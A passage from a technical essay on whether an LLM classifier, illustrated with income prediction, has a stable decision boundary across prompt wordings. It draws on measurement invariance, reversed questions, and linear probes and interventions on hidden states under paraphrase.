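The developer should run these tests both before and after applying a remedy, because the original model may already fail them. Huang and colleagues measured how often a model agreed with both a statement and its reversal, or rejected both, counting only pairs in which neither rating was neutral. The rate reached 27% for Gemma 3 4B and 14% for Qwen3-14B. Larger models contradicted themselves less, but they also gave more neutral ratings. Gemma 3 12B took a clear side in only slightly more than half of the cases. A remedy that makes a model more neutral would therefore lower this rate too, so the developer should also report how many pairs were counted.

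Scoring can also help prevent a model from doing well by repeating one wrong answer. *Hallucination-R1* (2026), which trains Qwen3-8B to answer difficult paraphrases correctly, counts a question as a success only if the model answers every accepted paraphrase of it correctly. On a two-class task, a model can still score well by always giving the more common answer, unless the test set contains enough cases of both classes.

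## Deciding whether the model has a decision boundary of its own

People who use a classifier tend to describe its boundary as a fact about the model, as in "it puts people with a bachelor's degree above $50,000 from age 34". If the cutoff is 34 under one wording of the prompt and 28 under another, that statement needs revising. How much depends on which of at least three things the speaker meant.

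### Three claims about a boundary

The weakest claim is that the model has a decision boundary under one fixed template. With two permitted answers and greedy decoding, the model gives each of the 1,920 inputs one label, so a boundary separates the "above" cells from the "below" cells unless every label is the same. The same is true of any deterministic program with two outcomes. For example, a program that answers "above" for odd ages and "below" for even ages has a boundary between every pair of neighbouring ages. A boundary under one template is therefore no evidence that the model's answers depend on an estimate of anyone's income.

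A much stronger claim is that the model has the same decision boundary for the task under every prompt template. An applicant who is told "the model would have accepted you with one more year of education" assumes this, since she doesn't know which of thirty wordings the employer used.

One can also claim that the model's hidden states contain a quantity that represents how likely this person is to earn more than $50,000, and that this quantity drives the answer.

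If an equivalent rewording changes even one label, and chance can't explain the change, then strictly speaking no single boundary holds for all templates. Each fixed template still has its own boundary, because it gives a definite grid of labels. The change doesn't settle the question about the hidden states, because two different mechanisms could produce the same labels. The internal quantity might stay at 0.2 under both wordings while one template adds 0.5 and the other subtracts 0.5 before the answer, or the quantity itself might change from 0.7 to −0.3. Perfect stability wouldn't settle the question either, since a model that ignores the person could give stable labels without such a quantity.

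Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the prompt template as part of the input, so the model has only one decision boundary. But an applicant with the same age and education could still get a different decision if the employer worded the prompt differently.

### Separating the case from the template

A single boundary for all templates is a matter of degree, and a simple formula makes the degrees visible. For input z and template t, write

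log-odds = s(z) + b(t) + e(z, t)

Here s is the part that depends only on the person, b is the shift that the template applies to everyone, and e is the part specific to this person under this template. To estimate them, the developer makes a table of log-odds with one row per person and one column per template. The average of a row is s, the average of a column minus the overall average is b, and e is what remains of each entry after subtracting s and b. If the answers are noisy, the developer has to average repeated runs first, or the noise will end up in e.

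Suppose many templates have given the values of s below for three people. The remaining columns show the log-odds under three other templates. Two of these templates only shift everyone's log-odds up or down by 0.5. The third has no general shift, but its e values for the three people are 1.6, −0.4 and −1.2.

| Respondent | s | Shift of +0.5 | Shift of −0.5 | Large e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, high school | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.6 |
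| 34, bachelor's degree | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| 50, master's degree | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

The two shifts move the cutoff but keep the three people in the same order, and only the 34-year-old's label changes. In the last column, the 22-year-old ranks highest and the 34-year-old lowest. No cutoff on s can produce those labels (above, below, above), so if many templates behaved like this, it would make no sense to say the model has its own ordering of people, let alone its own boundary.

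When b and e are both small, the model has one boundary for practical purposes. If |b + e| never exceeds 0.5, the boundary band contains only people with s between −0.5 and 0.5, and everyone else keeps the same label under every template.

When only b varies, the data don't determine where the zero of s lies, because adding 0.3 to every s and subtracting 0.3 from every b gives exactly the same log-odds. Setting the average b to zero fixes its position, but that position then depends on which templates are averaged. A second developer, whose templates all favour "above" by 0.5, would put the 34-year-old at 0.7 instead of 0.2, and neither developer would have made a mistake. Such a model has its own ranking of the people, which doesn't depend on this choice, but it has no cutoff of its own. Somebody has to choose one, preferably using data on real incomes.

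### The argument from a narrow band

One could object that this standard is too strict. A thermostat that switches on somewhere between 19.8 and 20.2 degrees still has a threshold of about 20. On this view, measuring a real boundary imperfectly would produce a narrow band, and only a wide or scattered band would be evidence against a real boundary.

This is correct but incomplete. The income map of Mayne and colleagues fits it well, as does Rhodes's finding that Claude Opus's labels flipped far more often on borderline cases than on clear ones. The fragmented maps of Zhao and colleagues do not fit it, but those patches appeared under a single prompt, before any rewording.

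However, a narrow band shows only that b and e are small compared with the differences in s between neighbouring inputs, and only for the templates tested. A band that is narrow on the grid can still contain a large share of the real applicants.

### Measurement invariance

Researchers who compare questionnaire scores between groups have faced this problem for decades. A country may score higher on a question about anxiety because its people are more anxious, or because the translated question sounds milder. A test has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in every group. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) applies this idea to personality tests for language models and treats it as a necessary condition for comparing scores between populations.

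Two numbers describe how a question works in a group. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a health questionnaire, defines the loading as the direct effect of the underlying trait on the answer, and the intercept as the expected answer from someone with an average level of the trait. If templates take the place of groups, b is the intercept, and the formula needs a loading λ as well:

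log-odds = b(t) + λ(t) × s(z) + e(z, t)

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* distinguishes three levels of invariance, which translate roughly as follows.

| Level | What is the same in every group | What it would mean for the income prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The set of questions that measures the trait | All templates measure the same underlying quantity |
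| Metric | Also the loadings | A one-unit difference between two people means the same under every template |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | One cutoff works for every template |

The translation is loose, because a questionnaire has many items per trait while a template gives one number per person, but it corrects a weakness in the additive formula. Suppose a template doubles everyone's log-odds, so that −1, 0.2 and 1.5 become −2, 0.4 and 3. The additive formula counts most of this change as e, although the order and the cutoff are unchanged. A large e is therefore a reason to check the ranking before concluding that no common order exists. Plotting the log-odds under one template against those under another helps identify the cause. A straight line that misses the origin indicates a shift, a slope other than 1 indicates a different loading, and wide scatter around the line indicates an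 e that neither of these explains.

Psychometricians also test for e directly. An item shows differential item functioning if it is unusually hard for one group even after correcting for the general difference between the groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) applied this test to benchmark questions in different languages. On MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the items differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions, with an average shift of 1.14 in log-odds. On MMLU, 31.8% did, with an average shift of 1.50. Across both benchmarks, this corresponds to a change of about 22 percentage points in the chance of a right answer. Adjusting a cutoff could not correct for this, because the shifts differ from item to item. However, translation changes a question far more than paraphrasing does, and a clumsy translation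 can make a question harder for anyone.

### Reversed questions

Reversing the question can partly fix the zero point that the additive formula leaves open. Suppose the log-odds of "yes" are 1.2 for "Is this person's income above $50,000?" and 0.4 for "Is this person's income below $50,000?" "Yes" is the more likely answer to both. If the bias towards "yes" is the same for both questions, it is half the sum of the log-odds (0.8), and the model's leaning towards "above" is half the difference (0.4).

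Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this method on personality questionnaires, which contain both "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". In their model, an answer is the sum of a trait, which pushes the two items in opposite directions, a response bias, which pushes them in the same direction, and noise. It follows that

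covariance of the two kinds of item = variance of the bias − variance of the trait

so the sign of the correlation shows which one dominates. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 language models. Over five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same number in reply to every item, but leaving them out did not change the sign for any trait. The bias was weaker in the ten proprietary models without disappearing.

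Variance shares, like the intraclass correlation, depend on the sample. If all 56 models had learned the same calm and agreeable manner, the trait would hardly vary between them, and bias would account for most of the variance even if each model's manner were perfectly stable. But Meyer and colleagues also found that the models' trait estimates lay near the middle of the scale on every trait, as happens when answers ignore the direction of the question. Their result weakens the case for ranking models by personality. It is less relevant to an income classifier, where what matters is how one model's predictions vary between people.

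The evidence from such comparisons is mixed. In the political ratings of Huang and colleagues, the variance between statements corresponds to s, and the variance between two versions of one statement mixes b and e. When the rewrites kept the meaning, the variance between statements made up 68–93% of the sum of these two variances, depending on the model and the rewrite. Schwager and colleagues, by contrast, found many questionnaire items on which equivalent rewordings explained more of the variation in the answers than five deliberately different personas did. Sadrieh's result on pairings of template and example also suggests that e is large.

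### The argument that there is no attitude to find

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) studied claims that language models hold the values of particular cultures. Such claims assume that a model's cultural leaning comes from the model and not from the test. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, or had the model reply with a number instead of the text of the option.

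These changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries, on a scale from 0 to 1. One format is therefore not enough to tell which country a model resembles. But staying within 0.114 is a strict test of whether the model has any attitude at all, because national averages lie close together, each averaging over many people who disagree. On a four-point scale, 0.114 is about a third of one step (0.33). A model could shift by that much and still agree strongly with some statements and disagree strongly with others under every format.

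Khan and colleagues re-examined an earlier finding that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. They had the model compare people from 11 countries, two countries at a time. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o favored people from some countries over others. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely a product of how researchers elicit them.

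Someone who values all lives equally would also choose "no preference" when it is available, and would have to pick something when it is not. In the formula, s would be close to zero for every pair, so b and e would decide the forced answers. GPT-4o would then have a stable attitude that the forced-choice test could not record. The neutral answers could also be a habit from training that hides small but real preferences. Khan and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a simple preference for whichever country came first can't explain the ranking. Repeating the forced choice under many wordings would help to decide between these explanations, because real preferences should produce roughly the same ranking each time.

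Adding a neutral option changes the question. If the income prompt offered "about equally likely" as a third answer, the model would probably choose it for the 34-year-old in the table, but that would not show that the model has no prediction for the 50-year-old.

Khan and colleagues qualify the claim in their title. They allow that cultural leanings may be stable in specific circumstances, and they caution against concluding from their work that such evaluations are fundamentally invalid. Income prediction may well be one of the easier cases, since a model can draw on what it has learned about age, education and pay, while an opinion question has no factual answer to keep the model's responses consistent.

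### Standards for an internal belief

If behaviour leaves the matter open, one can look inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what a researcher would have to find there before calling it a belief. They propose four standards, each of which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** the internal state should mostly be right on matters where one would expect the model to know the truth.
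- **Coherence:** the state should obey logic and probability, and a rewording that keeps the meaning should not change the belief that researchers read from it.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading the state should work across subjects, for example for cities as well as for numbers.
- **Use:** the model should actually rely on the state when it produces its answer.

Prompt sensitivity bears directly on the coherence standard, but a few flips near the boundary count little against a model, because Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence from models any more than from people. They also warn that coherence alone is not enough. The property "most Westerners believe this" is as stable under rewording as truth is. For the income task, a researcher might find a state that is the same under every template and predicts income fairly well, but represents only years of education.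 An 85-year-old with a master's degree would reveal the error, because she has many years of education but may not have a high income.

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer internal evidence partly because they saw the behaviour of language models as very limited, with no long-term planning. That reason has weakened since 2024 because models now work as agents. Their other reason, that researchers can inspect and alter every number inside an open model, still holds.

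A classifier can have a decision boundary without having beliefs. A logistic regression model that predicts income has exactly one boundary, and an internal quantity (the weighted sum) determines its answer, yet few people would say it believes anything about anyone's income. Saying that a language model has such a quantity is therefore a weaker claim than saying that it has beliefs. Coherence and use are the standards that matter most to someone who only wants to know whether the classifier treats a case the same way under every prompt.

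### Probes under paraphrase

To read a hidden state, researchers usually train a probe, a simple classifier whose input is the model's internal activations. They might collect activations for thousands of statements and train the probe to tell true statements from false ones. They can then apply the same probe to paraphrases to test whether the information is still in the same place, or train a new probe on the paraphrases to test whether the information is there at all.

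The old probe does well after light rewording. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe that separated correct from incorrect answers had an AUC of 0.926 (1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance) on unseen questions when the answers began with phrases such as "Simply put" or "To be precise". This was 7.2% lower than without the phrases, which are about the mildest change possible.

In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, in the style of a textbook, a patient, a clinical note and casual internet talk. Probes trained on the textbook style, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, had a mean AUC of 0.775 on new textbook items and about 0.68 on the other styles. Moving the probes to a different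 set of exam questions lowered AUC by twice as much. Training on all four styles recovered 0.061 AUC on average, so much of the loss across styles came from training on only one.

The best cutoff for turning probe scores into verdicts was much less stable than the AUC. For one model it ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles. This looks like the case where b varies but the order of the items stays the same. Some of the range may be accidental, though, because each style had only 200 items and the scores were badly calibrated.

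Like accuracy, however, an AUC can be 0.7 under two styles even if the probe ranks different statements wrongly each time. To show that a probe judges statements consistently, one has to compare its scores for the same statement across styles. Mishra and colleagues also measured a simpler quantity, the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was medically correct. On the two larger models, this did about as well as the probe and lost less when the style changed (0.063 compared with 0.095). These results therefore give no sign of a stable internal judgment behind the unstable answers.

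Two other studies are less encouraging. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested probes on models that had been trained on wrong answers. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases, even when the paraphrase only replaced some words. Because performance fell almost to chance, the probes had probably picked up the wording itself. These models had unusual training, so the result is more a warning about probes than a finding about ordinary classifiers.

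Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements by adding typos and stray punctuation, rearranging them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translating them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so the results can't be explained by the probes having seen only the original form. In nearly all of the ten models, the less a statement resembled ordinary text, the worse the probes separated true from false. The decline was just as steep on questions the model had answered correctly.

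Negation was an exception. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts fell to 40–60% once the statements included negations. Haller and colleagues' new probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals, which suggests that the information was still in the model's representations and the old probes had relied on the wrong part of them. Haller and colleagues did not test natural paraphrases because they considered it hard to generate faithful ones that were unusual enough. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of changing "Does this person earn more than $50,000?" to "Is this person's income above $50,000?"

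All this work concerns whether statements are true. A model may have learned that Paris is in France, but it has to forecast what one anonymous 34-year-old earned in 2018, because it can't have learned that. A quantity that represents a forecast might be more or less consistent under rewording than one that represents a fact.

### Altering the state

A probe can also succeed even if the model never estimates the person's income, because the prompt contains their age and education, and the probe could work out a likely income from the activations. To test whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Marks and Tegmark located a direction in the activations that separated true statements from false ones. They then pushed the activations for a statement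 such as "Paris is in France" towards the false side and checked the model's true-or-false answer. Mishra and colleagues count the result as evidence that models use such a direction.

Huang and colleagues' causal tracing also altered the model's internal state, and showed that the state at the end of the prompt carries the effect of the wording. But the clearest effects came from copying a layer's whole output, which doesn't isolate a quantity that represents the model's view of the policy. When they copied only the attention or feed-forward part in the larger models, the rating mostly moved towards neutral instead of back to the original stance.

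None of these studies tests both whether a single internal quantity stays the same across paraphrases and whether altering it changes the answer under each paraphrase. A developer with an open model could run both tests for the income task in three steps.

1. Run all the inputs under 20 templates, save the hidden state at the end of each prompt, and estimate s for each person.
2. Train a probe to predict s from the states under ten of the templates. Test it on the other ten, with people it has not seen, and compare its readings for the same person.
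3. Under each of those ten templates, push the state along the probe's direction far enough to raise the reading by 1, and check whether the log-odds rise by about 1. Then repeat with an equally large push in a random direction, which should do much less.

If the probe's readings stay steady across rewordings and changing the probed quantity changes the answer, the model has an internal quantity that could support a decision boundary, and the label flips arise later, when the model turns that quantity into an answer. If the readings change whenever the label flips, the model's assessment of the person depends on the wording. If the readings stay steady but changing the quantity has no effect on the answer, the probe has found information that the model doesn't use.

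### What an explanation can still claim

An applicant doesn't need such experiments to check a counterfactual, because it is a claim about predictions and can be tested under every template. In the earlier example, the prediction for people with a bachelor's degree switched from "below" to "above" at ages 27, 28, 28, 30 and 33 under the five variants. A 24-year-old with that degree is therefore "below" under all five. The claim "At 35 you would have been above" is true under all five variants. The same claim is true under three variants if the age is 29, and under none if it is 26.

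A counterfactual that fails under every variant of the prompt is false, as were most of the invalid ones that Mayne and colleagues rechecked. One that holds under three of five variants is true only for some prompts, so it can't be stated as a fact about the model, and an accurate explanation has to name the prompt or give the count. One that holds under all the variants is the best candidate for a statement about the model itself, at least for wordings like those tested.

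The youngest age that works under all five variants is 33, but 27 would have been enough under one of them. An employer who gives only robust counterfactuals will therefore sometimes tell applicants to change more than the prompt in use required.

For a 29-year-old with the same degree, three variants already predict "above" and two predict "below", so there is no single prediction to explain. The employer should say this before offering any counterfactual. If only b varies, a comparison can still hold under every template, such as that the model rates this applicant higher than a 24-year-old with the same degree and lower than a 35-year-old. If e is large, even that comparison may depend on the wording.
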